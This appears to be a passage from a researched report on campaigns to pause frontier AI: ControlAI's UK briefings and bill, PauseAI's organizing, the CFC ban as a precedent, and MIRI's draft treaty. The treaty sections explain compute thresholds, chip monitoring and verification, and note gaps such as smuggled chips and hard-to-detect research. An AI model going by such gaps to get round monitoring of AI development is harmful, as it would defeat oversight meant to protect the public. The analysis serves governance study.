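Advocates of a pause reply that an extreme demand makes moderate ones easier to pass. A bill that puts government evaluators inside AI companies looks like a compromise next to Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence, but if nobody asked for a ban, the same bill would be the extreme position from which negotiations start. Advocates also dispute that the public finds a pause extreme, because many people already think AI is moving too fast.

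The evidence for this reply is thin. In Simpson, Willer and Feinberg's experiments, radical aims alone did not help moderate groups. California's experience is ambiguous. SB 1047 may have made the much milder SB 53 look reasonable a year later, but the industry's lobbyists may also have learned from it which provisions to remove.

The two sides would also judge success differently. Someone who thinks audits and incident reports would make AI reasonably safe should care mainly about passing a law that requires them, and has good reason to keep the word "pause" out of the debate. But a moderate law that lets companies build superintelligence does little for someone who thinks it would probably kill everyone, so for them even a small chance of winning a ban may be worth the political damage.

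## Briefing lawmakers and organizing constituents in Britain and Europe

American politicians could ignore the public's unease about AI because few people based their votes on it. Two European campaign groups have tried different ways to get legislators to act anyway. ControlAI, a nonprofit, briefs politicians in person and asks them to take a public position, while PauseAI organizes their constituents.

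### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI began briefing British parliamentarians in September 2024 and asked each to sign a statement. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* explains that the aim was to build common knowledge of the risk of extinction, and that a signature is a signal anyone can verify. Each new signature also makes it safer for the next politician to sign.

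By May 5, 2026, more than 160 meetings had produced 125 signatures, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. That is a high success rate for a small group that relied almost entirely on approaching strangers, though politicians who accept such a meeting are probably more open to the argument than those who don't. Thirty-two of the signatories sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, which cannot pass laws for the whole country. The other 93 were split almost evenly between the elected House of Commons and the unelected House of Lords, so ControlAI had signed up about 7 percent of the 650 members of the Commons.

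ControlAI has also expanded abroad. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) counts 279 lawmakers briefed by March 2026, including some in Canada and Germany, along with more than 90 U.S. congressional offices. According to the report, ControlAI's work led to a series of hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament.

In Britain, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* asks for less than the group itself wants. It warns that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls on the government to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". The governing Labour Party made that promise in its election manifesto, but more than a year later it had not introduced a bill, as LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained. ControlAI's own proposals include a ban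 on deliberately developing superintelligence and a requirement to demonstrate safety before deployment, according to a speaker in a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

A signer can therefore support the statement without wanting AI to slow down. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), Luciana Berger, a member of the Lords who leads the campaign there, said success would include "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities". She also wants the government to recognize superintelligence as a security threat and put guardrails in place. If Britain followed her advice, it might get both stricter rules and another frontier developer.

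### Debates, an amendment and a bill

The House of Lords debated superintelligence twice in January 2026. In the first debate, one member urged the government to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and to push for an international ban (Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026)). Between the two debates, a minister declined to speculate about future legislation. Lord Hunt opened the second debate, thanked ControlAI for its support and said he was "no Luddite" (Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026)).

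ControlAI then worked with Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament (MP), on an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let the government order data centers to shut down in an emergency, and more than ten MPs from several parties supported it, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The prime minister's office did not list a shutdown power among the bill's main provisions when it described the bill on November 30.

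On September 8, 2026, Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted to ban superintelligence. ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage British security because it can overpower or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly developed it could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

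The draft would affect the speed of AI development well before anyone built a superintelligence. It applies the same penalties to automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work and decide how to do it without a person approving each stage. Developers would also have to take precautions against making their models much better at hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money or designing weapons.

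The bill had little chance of passing. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely succeed, and Sobel introduced his through a procedure that lets an MP without a government post argue briefly for a new law. The government said the ban was not the "right approach", though it was exploring narrower national security measures, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

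More than 70 MPs and peers (members of the Lords) nonetheless wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support a ban on superintelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that 15 of them were former ministers. They also wanted him to pursue an international agreement in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. The letter is better evidence of support for a ban than the 125 signatures, because the lawmakers explicitly asked for one.

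Burnham moved partway toward them on November 30. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four principles: humans should be able to control and correct AI, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should serve the public good. None of these principles directly limits how fast companies develop new models.

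It is hard to tell how much ControlAI contributed. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that his announcement came from talks with AI companies and other leaders, and from the AI Security Institute, which had just warned him that AI might outpace people's ability to control it (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He had little reason to credit a group whose bill his government had rejected. But the companies and the institute are the more likely cause, because they had access and technical evidence that campaigners lacked.

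### The legislator who agrees and does nothing

Da Rui and Fournes use an imaginary briefing to explain why persuasion might fail. An expert from ControlAI visits a member of the European Parliament (MEP) and convinces her that frontier AI could be catastrophic. To do something about it, she would have to use political capital, oppose an industry her government is courting and act before her colleagues do. Her constituents have never mentioned the subject, so she turns to the issues they do write about. If many of them had been writing to her about AI for six months, the same briefing would have given her a position she could defend.

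PauseAI's leaders say that at their conference in Brussels in February 2026, the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with them but asked for more public support.

They think an international pause needs five conditions:

1. The public must support it visibly enough that leaders gain by signing.
2. Experts and other influential people must broadly agree that pausing is responsible.
3. Several major powers must want it enough to make refusing unattractive.
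4. Negotiators must have a technical and legal plan ready.
5. Somebody must be able to turn a sudden crisis into political action.

PauseAI says it mainly helps supply the first, third and fifth, and leaves the others mostly to experts and policy groups. Its claim to help supply the third is the least convincing, because frontier developers work mainly in the United States and China. PauseAI does not operate in the United States, though PauseAI US does, and by mid-2026 it had no organized presence in Asia.

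The group had spent less than $600,000 since 2023, yet it had chapters in more than 15 countries and about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. The group says ControlAI's budget is about ten times as large as its own. In one campaign, 12 chapters sent thousands of emails to representatives in 14 countries.

On February 28, 2026, more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta to demand that chief executives publicly support a pause, according to PauseAI (2026). Only a handful had attended PauseAI's first protest in May 2023. But PauseAI organized the London march with groups concerned about the harms of existing AI products, so the turnout overstates the number who came because they feared extinction. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that people worried about current harms came to support a pause during discussions after the march. One participant disputed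 this and said that people at each table had only listed their concerns.

Eight MEPs, about 1 percent of the European Parliament, attended the Brussels conference. Da Rui and Fournes say the conference prompted Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs who steered the EU's AI Act through Parliament, to suggest conditional restrictions on developing models beyond certain capability levels. Such restrictions would directly affect the speed of frontier AI development, but Benifei only suggested them.

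Both groups use some of each other's methods. PauseAI's German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the national parliament, and its British branch organized the parliamentarians' letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro. An MP who opened a debate on AI safety thanked two PauseAI staff members for helping to prepare it (Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025)).

ControlAI's results count against the strongest version of PauseAI's argument, because dozens of MPs took a public position without much sign of pressure from voters. About half of the Westminster signers were peers, who never face an election and can say what they think. But signing is much less risky than defying a party leader in a vote, which is what PauseAI expects persuasion to fail to achieve.

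### Whether protests and phone calls change votes

Protests tend to be larger where many people already agree with the protesters, so simply comparing places with large and small protests would show little about the protests' effects. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, used rainfall to get around this problem. Rain kept some people home from the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held across the country on April 15, 2009. The researchers compared rainy and dry counties that had been about equally likely to have rain that day.

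Counties with dry weather had larger rallies and, 19 months later, cast more votes for Republican candidates for Congress. Each additional protester led to an estimated seven to fourteen more Republican votes. Members of Congress whose districts had larger rallies also voted more conservatively. This is good evidence that protests can change both elections and legislation. However, neighboring counties share the same weather, so the study has fewer independent comparisons than counties.

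The effect may not carry over to PauseAI. Tea Party supporters could express their views by voting Republican, but no major party in Europe campaigns for a pause, and PauseAI avoids taking sides between parties. The Tea Party protests also drew hundreds of thousands of people in hundreds of places. Even at fourteen votes per protester, 300 marchers would add 4,200 votes, or an average of 56 in each of London's 75 parliamentary constituencies.

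Contacting legislators directly can also work. *Call Your Legislator* (2015) describes a Michigan experiment in which Bergan and Cole randomly chose which state legislators would receive calls from constituents supporting an anti-bullying bill. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for it. Few companies had reason to fight that bill, whereas AI companies would fight a pause. British MPs also usually vote as their party tells them to, so callers would have to pressure the party's leaders as well as their own MP.

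PauseAI's software lets supporters send a personalized email to a representative in under a minute. This increases the number of messages, but da Rui and Fournes argue that messages matter partly because constituents took time to write them. A politician who knows an email took little effort may discount it.

### Three objections to building a movement

Governments often make security decisions without consulting the public. The U.S. Commerce Department, for example, forced Anthropic's best models offline without any mass movement asking it to. PauseAI's leaders concede that governments sometimes act without public pressure, but argue that a lasting international pause needs that pressure because it would hurt a powerful industry and a government's hopes of supremacy. They add that officials can reverse in a day what they did without public support. The restrictions on Anthropic's models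 ended quickly, which supports the second point.

Another objection is that a movement takes too long to build. Fournes was more than 80 percent confident that PauseAI could build a large and effective movement in under two years if it had ten times as much money. That would be too late if Amodei's warning about agents taking over the internet came true within a year. PauseAI's answer is to train organizers now so that they can absorb a surge of recruits after a crisis. The Tea Party affected an election within two years, but it had a national party to work through. In June 2026, PauseAI had only enough money to last until October.

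Better-organized interests might also use the political will that campaigners create for their own benefit. Critics point to the Interstate Commerce Commission. Congress created it in 1887 to restrain the railroads, but on some accounts it eventually protected them from competition. AI companies could similarly form an industry body, win seats on the panel that approves research and obtain an exemption for "safety" work. Smaller rivals would then have to stop while the largest companies continued toward superintelligence.

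PauseAI's leaders guard against this threat by making a single clear demand, which makes a diluted version easier to recognize, and by keeping the right to withdraw the PauseAI name from a chapter that abandons the mission. They also train members to expect such tactics. When one volunteer proposed ethical investment guidelines for AI, a colleague who had worked on climate change warned that companies could use them for greenwashing.

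These precautions protect the organization better than they protect a law. PauseAI can expel a chapter, but it can't stop a minister from adding an exemption late in the negotiations. ControlAI's draft bill closes one loophole by barring developers from using good intentions or compliance with the industry's own safety rules as a defense. Campaigners would still need enough influence to keep that clause in the final law.

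### What one parliament can do

Britain has more influence than most countries because Google DeepMind is based in London. A British ban would apply to its researchers there, but Google could move the work to California. ControlAI's draft would also ban deploying or operating a superintelligence in Britain, which could keep foreign companies from selling one there without stopping them from building it.

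Britain also depends on foreign AI developers. Oxford researchers told MPs in July that the country could not count on continued access to the most advanced AI (Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026)). If the government fears losing access, it may hesitate to confront the companies that provide it.

Britain's best opportunity is to bring other governments together. In 2023, it hosted a summit at Bletchley Park where the United States and China both signed a non-binding declaration on AI risks. Sobel wants the G20 presidency to restart international talks. G20 agreements are not legally binding either, so the Manchester Compact would need a separate treaty or national laws to take legal effect.

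Volunteers in PauseAI's Australian chapter argue that smaller countries can help because the United States and China may each distrust any proposal from the other. Canada, a middle power, set a precedent when it led the negotiations that produced the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. More than 160 countries eventually joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. If the same countries stayed out of a superintelligence treaty, nearly every frontier developer would be free to continue.

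## How a boycott, national laws and a treaty ended most CFC production

Unlike the landmine ban, the treaty that restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) includes the countries that mattered most. Jehn (2026) counts 197 members, including every country that ever produced significant amounts of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. PauseAI cites the treaty as a precedent and concludes that "we can also ban superhuman AI through a treaty". The case also shows how the three strategies can build on each other. American consumers turned away from aerosol sprays first, the US government then banned most sprays that contained CFCs, and an international agreement followed nine years later.

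CFCs are synthetic gases that manufacturers first used in refrigerators because the alternatives were poisonous or flammable. They later put them in spray cans, air conditioners and insulating foam. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which breaks down ozone. Chlorine is a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, so a thinner layer would cause more skin cancer. One of the two chemists recalls in IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* that they took their finding to politicians and the news media as well as to other scientists.

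### The fall in aerosol sales

Some companies acted before the federal government did. In June 1975, Johnson Wax, the fifth-largest American maker of aerosol sprays, announced that it would stop using CFCs, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. A month later, a federal safety commission rejected an environmental group's petition to ban CFCs in sprays. Other large consumer goods companies followed Johnson Wax. DuPont, an American chemical company, was the world's largest CFC producer, and *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) estimates that these decisions put as much as a quarter of its CFC business at risk.

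EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) reports that fluorocarbon emissions from American sprays fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, a drop of about 41 percent before any federal ban took effect. The legal scholar Sunstein writes in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that consumers cut their demand for sprays by more than half. Consumers may not have caused the whole drop in emissions, because federal agencies had proposed a phase-out in October 1976 and some manufacturers were probably preparing for it.

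The boycott required little of manufacturers or shoppers. Manufacturers could use other propellants or a hand pump, and the EPA thought shoppers might not notice the difference. Unlike QuitGPT, the boycott didn't send money to a rival producer.

From October 1978, US manufacturers could no longer make CFCs for most sprays. Regulators exempted uses they considered essential, such as some medical inhalers. American production of CFC sprays fell by nearly 95 percent.

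### How world production recovered

European governments thought the evidence was too weak to justify a similar ban and mostly settled for voluntary codes. European companies kept selling CFCs for sprays, and Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont and other American manufacturers lost an estimated 20 percent of the global market.

By the mid-1980s, growing use of CFCs in refrigerators, car air conditioners and foam had more than made up for the earlier decline in CFC use. Shoppers had no easy way to boycott these products, because nobody sold a refrigerator with a cheap, safe substitute for CFCs.

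In 1980 the EPA proposed extending its limits to these uses and eventually banning CFCs. The proposal was never adopted, because public interest had faded once the sprays were gone, the new Reagan administration disliked regulation, and scientists had lowered their estimates of the damage. The boycott and the ban had ended the use that was easiest to give up, and their success seems to have made it harder to end the others.

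### Why DuPont accepted international controls

DuPont promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, but it asked Congress to wait for that research. It later said it had expected any ozone loss to be gradual enough to leave time for study.

In 1985, British scientists reported a "hole" in the ozone layer over Antarctica, where ozone had fallen by 40 percent since 1957. Nobody had predicted such a rapid loss, and researchers disagreed about whether CFCs or natural causes were responsible. Still, the idea of a hole alarmed people much more than a slow decline had. The next year, DuPont's own scientists concluded that growing CFC production would significantly reduce ozone under almost any assumptions. In September 1986 the company publicly supported international limits.

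DuPont also had commercial reasons to do so. It expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, and few competitors had the skill to make them. Customers would not pay that much while CFCs were available, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs. It also feared a stricter American law, because EPA officials were saying that only an immediate 85 percent cut would stop chlorine from building up. DuPont had lost business to European rivals, so it wanted any new limits to apply to them as well.

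DuPont said it had simply followed the science. In March 1988, it announced a complete phase-out of CFCs less than a week after an expert panel reported ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere. An executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company had already made its choice in 1986, when it turned to substitutes.

The behavior of its main British competitor, Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), supports their view. ICI had access to the same research, but Britain resisted deep cuts on the company's behalf in 1987. According to Sunstein, ICI dropped its opposition once it saw more clearly how much it could earn from substitutes.

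The timing depended on the prospect of regulation as well as profit. CFCs had earned poor returns since the late 1970s, yet DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes in the early 1980s because it saw no market for them. The ozone hole made regulation likely, which made substitutes worth developing. The boycott and the 1978 ban had helped indirectly by leaving American CFC factories with spare capacity. This kept prices down, so DuPont had less to lose by giving CFCs up.

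The US government also had an unusually strong reason to act. The EPA estimated that complying with the treaty would cost the country $21 billion and bring almost $3.6 trillion in benefits, based on the cases of skin cancer and cataracts prevented. Even if no other country took part, the benefits would be about $1.4 trillion. Sunstein therefore argues that the United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma, since the benefits of cutting CFCs would exceed the costs whatever other countries did.

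But US controls alone would only have delayed the damage. Officials expected half of the ozone layer to be gone by 2100 without controls, 49 percent if only the United States acted, and 1.2 percent under the treaty.

### What the Montreal Protocol required

Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The United States had proposed a 95 percent cut in CFCs, and the Europeans had proposed a freeze. They compromised on a 50 percent cut by 1998.

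The treaty limits each country's consumption as well as its production, so a member cannot close its factories and import the same amount instead. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tons, imports none and exports 30 has a consumption of 70 tons. Under the original text, printed in the East German law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), from 1993 a member could no longer subtract exports to states that had not joined the treaty. If the 30 tons went to such a state, the country's consumption would count as 100 tons.

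Members also had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect, according to UNEP's *Article 4*. They were later to ban imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Negotiators had considered extending the ban to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with the gases. They dropped the idea because experts thought it impractical.

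The treaty gave developing countries easier terms, letting them increase their CFC use up to a specified level for ten years before they had to start cutting it. India and China had pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced more than 90 percent of its CFCs.

In 1990, the members agreed to end CFC production by 2000. They also created a fund through which rich countries would pay poorer countries' extra costs of complying. Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007, according to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008).

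The treaty therefore deliberately set unequal obligations, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does. Rich countries had to cut first and pay more, but developing countries also had binding deadlines, and all countries were supposed to reach the same end point.

### How trade measures made joining worthwhile

States are tempted to stay out of a treaty against a shared danger because they benefit from other states' cuts even if they don't join. Barrett has argued in several works that Montreal's trade restrictions removed this temptation. Barrett (2000) explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that once members penalize outsiders, every state prefers to join if enough others have, a situation game theorists call a coordination game.

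Suppose there are 101 countries, and each earns 1 from trading CFC products with each of the other 100. Cutting CFCs costs a country 20 more than it gains from its own cuts. Without trade measures, joining the treaty leaves a country 20 worse off however many others join, so none of them joins.

Now suppose members and non-members stop trading these products with each other. A country that stays out loses its trade with every member, while a country that joins loses its trade with every non-member and also pays the 20, unless a fund covers it.

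| Other countries that have joined | Loss from staying out | Loss from joining | Loss from joining if a fund pays the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| 55 | 55 | 65 | 45 |
| 70 | 70 | 50 | 30 |

Joining is better for a country once more than 60 others have joined, or more than 50 if there is a fund. Below that point, the same trade measures discourage countries from joining. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) therefore say in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that linking trade to a shared problem produces a coordination game "at best", in which the parties still have to get past the tipping point.

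Industrialized countries used more than 80 percent of the world's CFCs, so once the United States and Europe had joined the Montreal Protocol, a country outside the treaty had lost most of its potential market. India, which had been planning to make and use more CFCs, held out at first, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Two dozen countries took part in the original agreement in 1987, and by 1997 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, counted 163 that had ratified it.

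Members never had to impose the trade ban. Barrett thinks the threat was credible because CFC production would otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty, so members had a selfish reason to carry it out. When Russia later threatened to break its obligations, an implicit threat to restrict its trade was enough to change its mind.

In Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009), Barrett writes that the fund's payments left developing countries no worse off for joining, while the trade measures hurt any country that stayed out. Threatening a poor country's trade seemed fairer when rich countries were also offering to pay its costs.

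### How far the comparison with AI holds

The closest parallel between CFCs and frontier AI is the small number of producers. Fewer than half a dozen major companies stood to benefit from the switch to CFC substitutes, and only a few companies build frontier AI. Negotiators can bargain with an industry of that size, and if a few companies change their position, they can change a government's position too.

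AI training is harder to detect than CFC emissions. By the early 1970s, the British scientist James Lovelock had built an instrument that could measure tiny amounts of CFCs in the air, so researchers could check total emissions without any government's permission. Training an AI model leaves no such trace. Inspectors could look for large data centers, but from outside they could not easily tell whether the computers inside were training a new model or running an existing one.

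The state of the science in 1987 is more encouraging for pause campaigners, because governments signed the treaty before researchers had established what caused the ozone hole. Measurements from aircraft linked it to chlorine soon afterward. But a major scientific review had already concluded in 1986 that continued growth in CFC use would cause large ozone losses. AI researchers have no comparable forecast. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction, for example, is a personal judgment that nobody can check with an instrument. Like the ozone hole, the break-in at Hugging Face was sudden and changed experts' minds, but people can accept that it happened and still disagree about whether AI could kill everyone.

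The availability of substitutes is a much bigger difference. DuPont could stop selling CFCs and earn more from their replacements. A frontier developer, unlike DuPont or the food companies that went cage-free, has no safe replacement to sell. A treaty that guaranteed a market for safer systems might encourage companies to look for them, as limits on CFCs encouraged the search for new refrigerants. But DuPont had identified promising chemicals before the negotiations began.

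AI is also worth far more to the companies that make it than CFCs were. CFCs brought in about a billion dollars a year worldwide, roughly a fiftieth of OpenAI's revenue in late 2026. The CFC fund could calculate what a factory would spend to switch chemicals and pay that amount. It would be harder to calculate what China or the United States would be owed for giving up superintelligence.

Armed forces also used CFCs and related chemicals, but no government expected to lose international standing by giving them up. American officials fear that slowing AI development would weaken their country's standing. A trade ban has less effect on a state that wants AI mainly for its army, because such a state doesn't need foreign customers.

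CFCs also differ from AI in that each ton adds a little to the damage, so the treaty could do a lot of good while developing countries were still increasing their use. But if one superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, as Yudkowsky believes, a single country with a ten-year exemption could undo the benefit of everyone else's restraint. An AI treaty could still copy part of the CFC arrangement by letting countries that are behind catch up to a fixed level of capability, provided that level was safe.

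Trade measures are probably the most useful part of the Montreal Protocol for an AI treaty. A group of countries that controlled the supply of advanced chips could refuse to sell to countries outside the treaty, and joining would become more attractive as the group grew. PauseAI notes that a few countries often start a treaty and others join later. A chip ban could work that way only if the first members included the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands. Even then, China would have less to lose by staying out than India did in the 1980s, because it already has many advanced chips and makes some of its own.

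## A draft treaty to halt work on superintelligence

In November 2025, MIRI published a detailed draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence until people can develop it safely, which could take decades. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, which ended production of chemicals that factories had made for decades, such a treaty would have to stop developers from building something that does not exist yet, when nobody knows how close they are. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, condenses the draft's fifteen articles.

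### Limits on training, chips and research

Under Article I, each member promises not to develop or deploy superintelligence, not to permit work that materially advances toward it, and to prevent anyone on its territory from developing or deploying it. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether an AI has that ability, so the later articles set limits that inspectors can measure. The draft treats any unauthorized work beyond those limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

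The main limits apply to the computation a developer uses for training.

| Computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |

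The draft treaty would ban training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP or more, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ FLOP at which the California and New York laws apply. A run of that size would cost about a million dollars. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the treaty's threshold by mid-2025, and people could keep using those models under the treaty.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that its researchers would rather limit what a model can do than how much computation is used to train it. But developers find out what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late, whereas they can estimate the computation in advance. MIRI concedes that nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would take, and calls its choice of 10²⁴ FLOP a gamble.

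A second limit applies to chips. Anyone with more computing power in one place than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Scher and colleagues chose this number partly because of how long 16 chips would take to reach the training limits. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in a low-precision format that developers use for training. If a developer gets half of that in practice, the calculation is:

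- 16 chips × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ = about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second
- 10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) = about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days
- 10²⁴ FLOP takes 100 times as long, or about two years

Someone with 16 undeclared chips could therefore pass the monitoring threshold in a week but would need two years of continuous training to break the ban. A data center with 100,000 H100s could break it in less than three hours.

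Article VIII restricts research because better algorithms would let developers do more with the same computation. The restrictions cover methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and improvements to AI chips and their manufacture. The treaty's staff would decide which of this work to monitor and which to ban. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on specific applications such as drug discovery could continue.

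### Who would run the treaty

An Executive Council would govern the treaty. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could act only if both agreed. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections, keep a list of permitted training techniques and adjust the thresholds. In an emergency, its director could change the thresholds for thirty days without the council's approval.

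Any member could ask for an inspection of a suspicious site. If the council approved, the country being inspected would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. A country would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year.

A member accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The council could then order extra monitoring, make the member give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions," which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centers. Article XII describes these actions as a last resort and requires the attacker to explain its purpose publicly and stop once the threat has ended. A member could act before the council reviewed the evidence, and the other members would promise not to retaliate against a measured action.

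A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to disable its large chip clusters or hand them over. If it then tried to build superintelligence, it could still face protective actions.

### How inspectors would check

Inspectors would first have to locate the chips. Companies would declare what they own, and officials would check these declarations against manufacturers' sales records. Satellites can spot the largest sites by their size, heat and power lines. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Inspectors might also visit aluminum smelters, which use comparable amounts of power, to check that none has become a data center.

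All these methods exist today, but they work much better on large sites. The table combines the draft's timetable with MIRI's judgments about how easily governments could find clusters of each size.

| H100s or equivalent | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target date for monitoring | Ease of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Probably easy |
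| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Possibly quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Probably unreliable |

Smuggled chips are especially hard to track because sales records may not show where they went. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Tracking new chips should be easier, because TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors and inspectors could follow each chip from the factory. China's own chip industry would need the same monitoring.

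Governments would then consolidate the chips in monitored sites. Large data centers could stay where they are. Owners of small clusters would move their chips into shared facilities and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. This needs no new technology, although some facilities might need more space. In the United States, the government might have to compensate owners whose property it took.

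Checking what the chips are doing is harder. The treaty would still let companies run existing models, so inspectors would need to distinguish that from training. With 2025 methods, training required chips to exchange data much faster than running a model did, so connecting them with slow cables could make large-scale training impractical. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun samples of the declared work. If these measures didn't give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Inspectors can already confirm that chips are off.

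Remote monitoring would need new technology. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop controls inside chips that could withstand a capable government. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes adding equipment to existing data centers instead. It would work as follows:

1. Devices on the network cables record the data passing between the chips.
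2. The data center's operator keeps the records and gives inspectors a hash of each one, a short code that reveals any later change to the record.
3. Inspectors choose some records at random, and an isolated computer reruns the work to check that it matches.
4. The inspectors receive only the result both sides agreed to disclose, so the operator's data stays secret.

Cankaya says the system could in principle use parts already on the market, but it is still a design that engineers need to test. They also need a way to tell cheating from a malfunction, because a treaty could collapse if one side treated every computer error as a violation. The system can check only data centers that inspectors know about.

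Governments would rely mostly on people to monitor researchers. The leading AI companies employed roughly 5,000 technical staff in 2025, and Scher and colleagues think only hundreds were critical to frontier development. Governments could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations. Treaty members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. The International Science and Technology Center, which found peaceful work for Soviet nuclear researchers after the Cold War, is a precedent. But a few people looking for a better algorithm on ordinary computers would be very hard to detect, and no technology under development would solve that.

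### Whether the treaty would bind developers equally

The draft sets nearly equal rules. Its training limits apply to Google, DeepSeek, universities and armies. But inspectors could use less intrusive methods at military and intelligence sites. A company that trained a powerful model before the treaty could also keep selling access to it, while a newcomer could not train an equally powerful one.

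Even with equal rules, the treaty would burden some countries and companies more than others. The United States would give up its lead in AI, which Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their plan. Frontier developers would lose far more than companies that only use AI, which could carry on almost as before. Small countries have few developers to restrain, but MIRI expects some of them to hesitate because monitoring would cost a lot relative to their economies, so it suggests that richer members share the expense. The draft requires the council's members to pay for the regular budget.

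The treaty would be least equal in its enforcement. The council approves special inspections by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites, but smaller members would have no veto. The draft partly makes up for the American and Chinese vetoes by having each of the two countries use its intelligence services to watch the other.

Threats of force would also be much more credible against weak countries than strong ones, because bombing an American or Chinese data center could start a nuclear war. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the attacks on nuclear or other weapons programs in Iraq and Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons. Their other example is North Korea, which the United Nations sanctioned after a nuclear test.

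### States outside the treaty

To press other countries to join, members would refuse from the start to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them. This is a stronger version of the Montreal Protocol's trade measures. MIRI also suggests banning imports of AI services from non-members. Countries that joined could use the coalition's computers for approved purposes and get technical help. MIRI expects the chip embargo to become more effective over time as non-members' existing chips wear out.

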